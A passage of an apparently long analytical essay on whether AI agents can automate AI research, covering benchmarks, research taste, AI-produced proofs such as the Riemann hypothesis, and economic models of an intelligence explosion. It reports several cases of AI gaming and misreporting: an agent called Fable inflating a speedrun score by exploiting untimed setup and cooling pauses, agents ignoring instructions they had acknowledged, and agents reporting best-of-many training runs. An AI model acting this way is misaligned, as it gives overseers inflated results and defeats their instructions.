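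Fable's main idea was to start training on shrunken images, which take less time to process, and switch to full-sized ones later. Researchers had long used this trick on larger image collections, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 records. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also considered it but never tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 listed the idea and then wrongly stated that the fastest existing programs already used it.

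This comes closer than InnovationEval to a comparison in which only ability varies. The models had the same tools and budget, and even the weaker ones knew the trick, so they differed in recognizing that it was worth trying. That looks more like reasoning than know-how. The comparison is imperfect because Fable also remembered more of the earlier record-setting programs. The task is also a weak test of the third limit, because each experiment takes only two seconds.

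The task had a clear score, but Fable inflated it by exploiting the way the researchers measured time. The timing program measured an improvement of 22%, and only 7.6% remained after the researchers removed the changes that did this. For example, Fable prepared data before the clock started and added an untimed one-minute pause so that the chip could cool down and run faster. It often used such tricks after it had declared its work finished and the software had prompted it to continue.

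Agents have also beaten experienced people on problems of more practical importance. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues in August 2026, describes AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

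This is the best evidence in these tests that an agent can do without experts' know-how. The 28 researchers presumably had plenty of it, yet their ideas did worse. But as the title indicates, somebody had already defined each failure and found a way to measure it. People had therefore done much of the work of deciding what would count as an answer, which is the part that went badly in the shadow evaluations. Experiments on small models also take little compute, so the agents could learn by trial and error some of what an expert knows from experience. Kirgis and colleagues list other successes of this type, such as agents that beat people at speeding up the training of small language models.

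The Decoder reports that an OpenAI researcher gave GPT-5.6 Sol a loosely worded prompt and that Sol then carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna. The prompt told Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable GPUs, start the training script and check that everything was running properly. Much of the know-how was apparently already in OpenAI's configurations and script. When Sol had to invent a post-training method, it achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. The contrast fits the idea that agents can use know-how once people have put it into files, though running an established recipe is also easier than improving on one.

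All the tests with a public score used far less compute than a company uses for a leading model. OpenRSI, a research group preparing a larger set of tests, plans a pre-training task with 18,432 GPU-hours per run and a post-training task with 20,864, six to seven times the allowance in InnovationEval. Larger runs would give agents fewer chances for trial and error per GPU-hour, and would show whether they can choose experiments well when each one uses a lot of compute.

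### Longer tasks and work that needs judgement

METR, the evaluation group, measures AI progress by models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can finish at a given success rate. To estimate it, METR times people on a large set of tasks. METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

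Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled every four months. Models were much weaker on the new tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

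The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems reliable, even though the horizons are uncertain. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but horizons that double every four months grow by that factor in about five months.

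The gap between test tasks and ordinary work is larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every four months, they would take about 20 months to reach the current extrapolated level. Naam argues that they are growing more slowly, so the gap is widening.

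Such a gap could arise because ordinary work depends more than test tasks do on knowing a company's code and habits, which would make it a gap in know-how. But it could also arise because ordinary work has vaguer goals and less reliable feedback. The failed test designs are just as hard to interpret. The models may have reasoned badly about what makes a good test, or they may have lacked information about which questions METR's staff were struggling with at the time. METR could find out by giving a model the staff's internal discussions and asking for new designs.

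### Research taste

Agents mostly do research in the tests above, but in *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models only judge it, by choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

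These scores are imprecise because the test used only 92 pairs. A model guessing at random would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so even the best August result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The November scores therefore don't show that newer models have worse taste. They do suggest that taste doesn't improve automatically with general ability, because GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available and should have done well if judging proposals mainly required reasoning. The lack of improvement is some evidence that taste depends on experience the models don't have.

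However, TASTE measures agreement with experts, and nobody ran the rejected proposals to see whether the experts were right. Experts in a field may share fashions as well as good judgement. Separating the two would require a test in which people and models predict which of two experiments with known results turned out to be more useful.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that two parts of research taste, designing studies and choosing questions, can develop at different speeds. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which were which. The graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost every leading model released since January 2026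 to his. They still found the newest models' questions less valuable than Snyder's, though this result is weak because the human graders disagreed about which questions were valuable. The methods for designing a convincing study are in textbooks, whereas a good question depends more on what researchers in the field already know and care about.

Hall and Myers also mention a contrary analysis of AI research by the group P-Zero, which claims that models' "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Its findings may differ from TASTE's because the two measure different things. Choosing the next experiment in a project with a clear goal is probably easier to learn than choosing which project to fund, because the results arrive sooner.

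Researchers have tried to teach taste with rules and with examples. In early pilot runs by Kirgis and colleagues, agents committed to one approach too soon. The researchers then told them to explore for a minimum time, but let a second agent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agents acknowledged the instructions and later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues also had Fable 5 read the logs of the pilot runs and rewrite the agents' instructions. It made sweeping changes based on single incidents, much the same mistake the agents had made in their research. Hall and Myers gave their models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, but the models' questions still fell short.

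Reinforcement learning might work better because it doesn't require anyone to put taste into words. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI judge that reliably recognized good research could drive rapid progress, since models could train against it as they now train on mathematics and code. TASTE suggests that current models aren't reliable enough to serve as that judge. A model trained against a poor judge would learn to raise its score without doing better research, much as Fable learned to do with the timing program.

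Companies could instead train a model on the experiment outcomes in their own logs, including the failures. But the logs cover only experiments that somebody chose to run. To learn whether a rejected idea would have worked, a company would have to test it, and ideas whose benefits appear only in large training runs would take the most compute to test.

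## Mathematics as a comparison case

Mathematicians can test ideas without training runs, and most need no equipment. They record their results in papers and books, and a computer can check a proof if somebody writes it out in enough detail. If unwritten know-how and slow experiments are what hold automated researchers back in other fields, AI should advance fastest in mathematics.

AI advanced very fast in mathematics in 2026. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, AI first solved a fairly famous open problem in May. By late November, it had solved or helped to solve two of the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars.

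### Proofs that a computer can check

An ordinary proof skips steps that a trained reader can fill in. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author has to write every definition and step as code, and a program called a kernel accepts or rejects each one. Lean's users share a library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib, which they began in 2017 and which now has more than a million lines, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). Mathlib is an unusually pure example of codified knowledge, because anyone can build on one of its theorems without meeting the author or understanding the proof, much as a laboratory could use a turnkey laser.

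The skipped steps in ordinary proofs are mostly relational tacit knowledge, and AI can now supply them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude translated the proof of the theorem into Lean in August 2026, in about eleven days. People had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so much of the work was spelling out steps that specialists leave for each other to fill in. The builders of TEA lasers had to visit someone to fill such gaps, but Claude could guess at a missing step, and Lean's kernel would reject a wrong guess almost at once.

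### The results of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about a function whose inputs are points on a plane. The hypothesis is that all the points where the function equals zero lie on one straight line, apart from some easily located exceptions. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the number of primes up to a given value follows a simple estimate.

Anthropic had an unreleased Claude model try to prove the hypothesis in the summer. Its first 650 ideas all failed. In a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, downloaded 54 papers, and produced a new result about the share of zeros that lie on the line. Anthropic calls this an unintended by-product and an example of AI extending mathematicians' ideas. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, gave Claude more credit, telling Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea"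 and that Claude seemed to have found one.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports the release and says the three withdrawn manuscripts had a sign error. The model had started with about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). People therefore did very little on each problem beyond stating it, although stating a problem precisely is itself a contribution. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems, but a low success rate is not an obstacle when failed attempts use few resources.

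The Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved later that month. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* on-off switches can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. People had found faster methods, but the exponent in all of them was a fixed fraction of *n*. The hypothesis, proposed by two computer scientists in 1999, was that no method could do better. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. On the page where it published the work, Anthropic labels the paper as mostly AI-generated and says that people understand "some parts".

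A person was much more involved in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had hoped to work on the problem since student days and had tried to learn every tool that might apply. Mathematicians had already proved a parallel statement in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers, and one proof counts certain points several times over. There is no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge found a simplified case in which two ideas combined to get around this, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. Claude then proposed a long chain of standard constructions called theta lifts, each imitating one extra count. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", Alpöge wrote in the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

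Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled it, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the statement already in Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof as correct. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version about 220 times shorter. It also passed every check Rubinstein (2026) ran in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

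### Better reasoning or more knowledge

Mathematicians had access to nearly all the written material these models had learned from. The results are therefore fairly close to a comparison that holds recorded knowledge fixed and changes only the reasoner, and the models got further than the best people had. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the cleanest case, because nobody steered the model toward the core algorithm. Experts had not expected such progress so soon. Williams notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

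But mathematicians who have access to the literature still have to learn it. Under Jones's burden of knowledge, a mathematician who wants to combine several specialties must first spend years learning each one. Alpöge admits to having little mastery of one area that the proof relies on heavily, and Claude supplied the knowledge of that area. Some of what looks like superior reasoning may come from a single model having learned the whole literature. Developers could separate reasoning from knowledge by training a model only on texts up to some early date and seeing what it works out for itself, but no result from 2026 does this.

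The proofs also depend on a great deal of earlier work. Rubinstein has compiled a census of the published results that the Riemann proof uses, and Anthropic's 3-SAT paper has 92 references. Alpöge's timeline of the discovery starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result from its model, and ends on 16 November, when a rival's mathematician and model finished a proof that built on it. The short version of the proof has 76,000 lines and a more readable edition has 300,000, both much less than Mathlib already contained. Line counts are a crude measure, but a reasoner without Mathlib would first have had to write an equivalent library.

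Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis appeared within about a day of each other. *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (New York Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October. As in Henrich and Muthukrishna's examples of simultaneous invention, the ingredients may already have been in circulation, but they had presumably been available for some time without people putting them together. The coincidence fits a view in which accumulated knowledge makes a discovery possible and a strong enough reasoner determines when it happens.

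Unwritten judgement still helped in choosing where to look. In September OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for fluids can produce infinite speeds. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies this, according to Scientific American. The dispute is about a hint rather than a proof, which suggests that mathematicians value knowing which method is promising. Alpöge provided that kind of guidance on the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's October results and Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm seem to have needed far less of it.

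The Riemann proof also reverses the usual problem of tacit knowledge. Checkhov could get a high Q from sapphire without being able to say everything that mattered, whereas every step of the proof is on record but nobody yet understands the whole. Rubinstein's working guide runs to 265 pages and assumes thirteen hypotheses without proof, so the reader has to rely on the Lean code for them. Williams says the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Other mathematicians can already use the theorem, but they can't yet learn the craft behind it.

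### Patel's inference

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI research to follow mathematics. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel largely agrees, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research should need them even less. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a concept like group theory more than a long list of settled conjectures, while AI companies want recipes that train better models with less compute, whether or not anyone can explain them. Persistence and a wide knowledge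 of neighbouring fields, which produced this year's proofs, should therefore be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

Patel's example is the Transformer, which appeared in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in print. This is plausible, but the right combination of ideas is easier to see in hindsight. A researcher in 2015 would have seen many other combinations that looked just as good, and would have had to train models to find out which worked better. InnovationEval posed a similar challenge with a more recent method, and the agents didn't find it.

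Cindy Wu objects that the hard part of AI research is turning a vague goal into a score that a model can't cheat. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research already has such scores, above all the loss on text that a model has not seen. Other scores could be how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

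Loss is easy to measure, but it can mislead, as the SmolLM3 team found. The other proposed scores are harder to game, but each requires a trained model, and the general relativity test requires one trained from scratch on old books.

Patel also cites a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, mainly because researchers had improved their filters and their methods for producing synthetic text. Patel takes this as good news for automation, since neither kind of work requires expertise outside machine learning. But the study used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, perhaps as much as $100,000, to answer one question about methods that were already public.

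People who have seen the same results still disagree about what comes next. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation that Patel hosted, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

### How AI research differs

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. The forum essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that developers have needed relatively little research to train superhuman systems where a program can easily check answers, as in board games and formal proofs. Mathematics may therefore have come early because it is easy to train on, not because its knowledge is written down. The CIFAR-10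 speedrun supports this explanation, because an agent also set a record on that task, which is part of AI research but gives a score within two seconds.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the entire original proof in under 28 minutes. Most tests in AI research are far slower. Testing 650 ideas one after another, with a week-long training run for each, would take twelve and a half years. Companies can run many tests at once and make most of them smaller, so the real delay would be much shorter, but every failed test still uses chips that another experiment could have used.

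Training results are also noisy. Fable 5 and Sol gained by repeating training runs and reporting the best score, but an agent gains nothing by resubmitting a proof, because the kernel gives the same result every time. Even in mathematics, this protection covers only proofs written in Lean. The Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), says that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code that a computer could check.

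Effects that appear only at scale have no real counterpart in mathematics, because a proof covers every case at once. The 3-SAT result describes what happens as *n* grows without limit, and on its own it doesn't guarantee a faster program at any size people use. An AI company needs the gain at one particular size, and often can't be sure of it without training a model that big. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues from public statements that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pre-training, the main stage of training, before its efforts paid off around March 2026. If this outsider's reconstruction is right, some of the best-funded researchers in the field were stuck for two years on a problem of scale, and a model they later trained solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours, by Patel's account.

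Finally, models can learn most of mathematics from public writing, but the leading AI companies keep their best methods to themselves. An agent inside such a company could read its archive, which would close much of this gap for that company alone. Adding to the archive would still be slower than adding to Mathlib, because an agent can check a new proof and build on it the same day but must wait for training runs to show whether a new training method works.

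## Economic models of researchers, experiments and computing power

A company that replaced its thousand AI researchers with a million automated ones would still have the same number of chips. If every promising idea needs a training run, most of the million would spend their time waiting for chips. They would also use some of the chips themselves, because they run on the same kind of hardware as the experiments. Economists have a standard formula for what happens to output when one input grows and another stays fixed. Much of the dispute over how fast automated research could go is about one number in that formula, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

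### The production function

That number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Let *L* be research labour, *K* the compute for experiments, and *Y* the pace of research. The constant-elasticity production function is

*Y* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where γ is the weight of compute. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the limit it approaches, *Y* = *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ).

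Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight (γ = 0.5), that both start at 1, and that only labour grows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace of research with 1,000 times the labour | With 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 266 | About 250,000 | None |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold rise in labour roughly doubles the pace of research, and a further thousandfold rise adds almost nothing. Amdahl's law gives the same result for a research cycle that is half human work and half waiting. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, adding researchers can speed up research only up to a limit.

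The effect of unlimited labour also depends on the weights. If the company was already short of chips before it automated anything, γ might be 0.8, and with an elasticity of 0.5 unlimited labour would make research only 25% faster. If γ were 0.2, research would become five times as fast.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to staff, the companies bought far more compute per employee, as expected if compute and people can easily replace each other. The estimate was 2.58, which means that a company whose wages double relative to the price of compute will use about six times as much compute per employee.

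However, larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This time they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

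The same data can give both answers, depending on whether compute is measured in raw terms or in frontier-sized experiments. If a company's research compute per employee and its largest training run both grow a hundredfold, each employee has a hundred times as much compute but can run only as many frontier-sized experiments as before. Compute became much cheaper between 2014 and 2024, but training runs grew so fast that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. The companies paid that price rather than use more people and run fewer experiments, which suggests that people were a poor replacement for experiments.

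The data can't show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

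The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When they used a different method, the estimated elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but an elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research, whereas 2.58 does not. The ceiling makes little difference at first, though. With equal weights, it would be about 325 times the current pace, and a thousandfold rise in labour would still speed up research about 16-fold.

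### Gains that appear only at scale

The need for frontier-sized experiments depends on how well small ones can replace them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, although they were studying a different question. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

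The researchers took a small modern Transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer itself, gave 21.7-fold, but the measured total was only 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlapped. The earlier calculation, in which thirteen savings of 10% made nearly a fourfold multiplier, assumed no overlap. Even with generous allowances for inventions the researchers had not tested, the total stayed below 100-fold.

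Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as compute increases. The larger was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older network design that processes text one step at a time. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of quality, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain for an early Transformer.

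The other change was in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. A 2020 recipe by Jared Kaplan and colleagues put too much into size. The Chinchilla recipe of 2022 corrected this, for a 3.7-fold gain at the amounts of compute typical in 2023 and almost no gain at small amounts. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models used in the 2020 experiments.

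Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain, and the two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. These figures are extrapolated a long way from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test better training data, which Patel and Han found to be more important than better designs. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two designs' trends by 25% in either direction.

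Small experiments can therefore overstate or understate how much an idea will help at larger scale. In the data filter example, the saving shrank as the runs grew. A researcher testing an idea like the Transformer at small scale might drop it because the gain looked unremarkable. Some ideas might worsen small models but improve large ones.

Researchers can partly get around this by testing an idea at several small sizes and checking whether its advantage grows with size. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage this way, using models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, but they already knew that the Transformer had succeeded. Kaplan's team also fitted trends to small models, without hindsight, and got the wrong answer.

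### Forethought's model

The research organization Forethought has made the most detailed case that automated researchers could speed up progress without new chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine that AI does all AI research while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, who improve the software further, but improvements also get harder to find.

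In a simplified version, one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many would fit into eight months, though physical limits would stop the process at some point.

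Whether an explosion occurs depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. An explosion requires *r* to be above 1, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. At *r* = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer, and at *r* = 3 it takes 37% less time.

Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. Their central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. These figures leave out several kinds of improvement, such as better ways of using a model after training, so Eth and Davidson raise their overall guess to between 1 and 4.

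They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because compute was growing throughout the period and may have contributed. They also say researchers may have kept finding easy improvements because each new scale of hardware made new ones possible, and they suggest checking whether advances like the Transformer depended on hardware growth. Gundlach and colleagues' results, released eight months later, suggest that much of the Transformer's value did depend on it, which is a reason to prefer the lower half of the range.

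### Replies to the compute objection

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the objection in terms of the production function. If the two inputs are weighted equally, economists' estimates for labour and physical capital in other industries imply that unlimited labour would speed up AI research by a factor of between 2 and 100. One estimate for American manufacturing, cited by Epoch AI, implies a limit of about six. Forethought thinks these figures are weak evidence about AI research, for several reasons.

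Some of the reasons concern the estimates themselves, which come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. The estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. They also tend to be higher when measured over long periods, perhaps because firms reorganize to use whichever input is plentiful, and automated researchers might reorganize in days. These are good reasons to distrust a limit of six, but we can't derive a better estimate from them.

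Forethought also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and that experiments need less compute as software improves. A sceptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative. Forethought replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet progress has not slowed. Gundlach and colleagues' work makes this reply less convincing. Each frontier-sized experiment was far larger than before and could reveal gains that had been invisible at smaller sizes. Researchers with fixed hardware would lose that advantage.

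Companies may also be able to predict the results of large training runs from small ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known method will behave at a larger size is easier than discovering which of two methods will work better at that size.

The most persuasive reply is that AI systems can improve in ways that take little compute, such as better prompts, better software around the model, and short additional training. An intelligence explosion needs only one method that keeps yielding improvements. How much these methods can achieve without a better underlying model is unknown.

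Long training runs are a separate obstacle, since even perfect software can't help until a new model is trained with it. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10% shorter than the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months.

Forethought concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute bottlenecks would slow an explosion only in its later stages. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson estimate a 30% to 60% chance of a software explosion of any size. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress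 into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

### Thorstad's case against fast growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that forecasts of this kind rest on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately defended. He thinks anyone who predicts years of accelerating growth needs very strong evidence, because rapid growth usually levels off. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

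Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years only because the semiconductor industry increased its research effort 18-fold. Thorstad attributes the difficulty to the problems themselves, so automated researchers would face it too.

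The fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't rule out an explosion, because Forethought's model already includes it. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, and an 18-fold increase in research effort is about four, so chips improved by roughly five doublings for each doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson put *r* for AI chips at about 5 by a similar method. The main problem with the comparison is that chip researchers also had increasingly expensive factories and equipment, whereas the model's automated AI researchers have only the hardware they started with.

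Thorstad also argues that one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process, and that physical resources take time to obtain. These points apply most strongly to building chips and power plants, which a software explosion would not require, but compute for experiments could still be a bottleneck.

Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and the prediction of protein shapes. Thorstad challenged defenders of an intelligence explosion to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizons, which appeared later, are a candidate, although they too grew while companies were using exponentially more compute. The argument is still a good reason to interpret *r* cautiously, because doubling software efficiency may only slightly improve what the system can do.

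Davidson co-wrote *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics. It offers evidence and a new model in support of fast growth, but claims only that the hypothesis "continues to demand serious attention". Thorstad could accept much of that and still say that defenders have not met the burden of proof.

### A newer estimate

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), who works at GovAI, objects to a different feature of Forethought's approach, the assumption that research depends only on the total quantity of labour. Under that assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it can do per chip, and argues that an intelligence explosion requires both to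 grow fast enough.

The share of research tasks that AI can do seems to be growing fast enough. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. This gives a return of 3.45, and anything above 1 is sufficient. The calculation assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI, but METR found that models are much weaker on tasks that require judgement, so the true figure could be much lower.

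The return for work per chip is closer to the threshold, at 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency growth would be the most valuable input to measure better, because it alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

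The model deliberately leaves out compute for experiments, and a rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight and an elasticity of 1, and that research compute has grown as fast as the budgets for notable training runs, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 4.1-fold a year. Labour and compute together then grew about 3.1-fold a year, so efficiency doubled only 0.8 times for each doubling of the combined input. With compute fixed, doubling labour would yield just 0.4 doublings of efficiency. If experiments need less compute as software improves, as Forethought argues, the figure rises to about 0.6, still well short of what an explosion requires. Gains in capability or a smaller weight for compute would raise it further. Still, how much compute contributed to past progress seems at least as important as anything the simulations varied.

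### Taste as a saving on experiments

All these models treat an experiment as a fixed amount of compute, but researchers learn more from a better-chosen experiment. *You can't skip exploration*, a forum essay, divides research into three factors: how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each result, and how well they choose what to try. Choosing well depends on research taste and on reasoning about what a test would reveal.

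In the production function, better research taste, meaning better choices of experiments, has the same effect as more compute. Suppose that automated researchers learn as much from one training run as people now learn from three. With an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold rise in labour then speeds up research sixfold instead of twofold. With an elasticity of 1, it speeds up research 55-fold instead of 32-fold. Taste therefore helps most when compute is the tightest limit, because tripling what researchers learn from each run then triples the maximum speed-up.

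The only figure for the size of this effect is a guess. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one. Their median answer was six times. This estimate includes every difference between the best and typical researchers, such as coding speed, and does not cover researchers better than any person.

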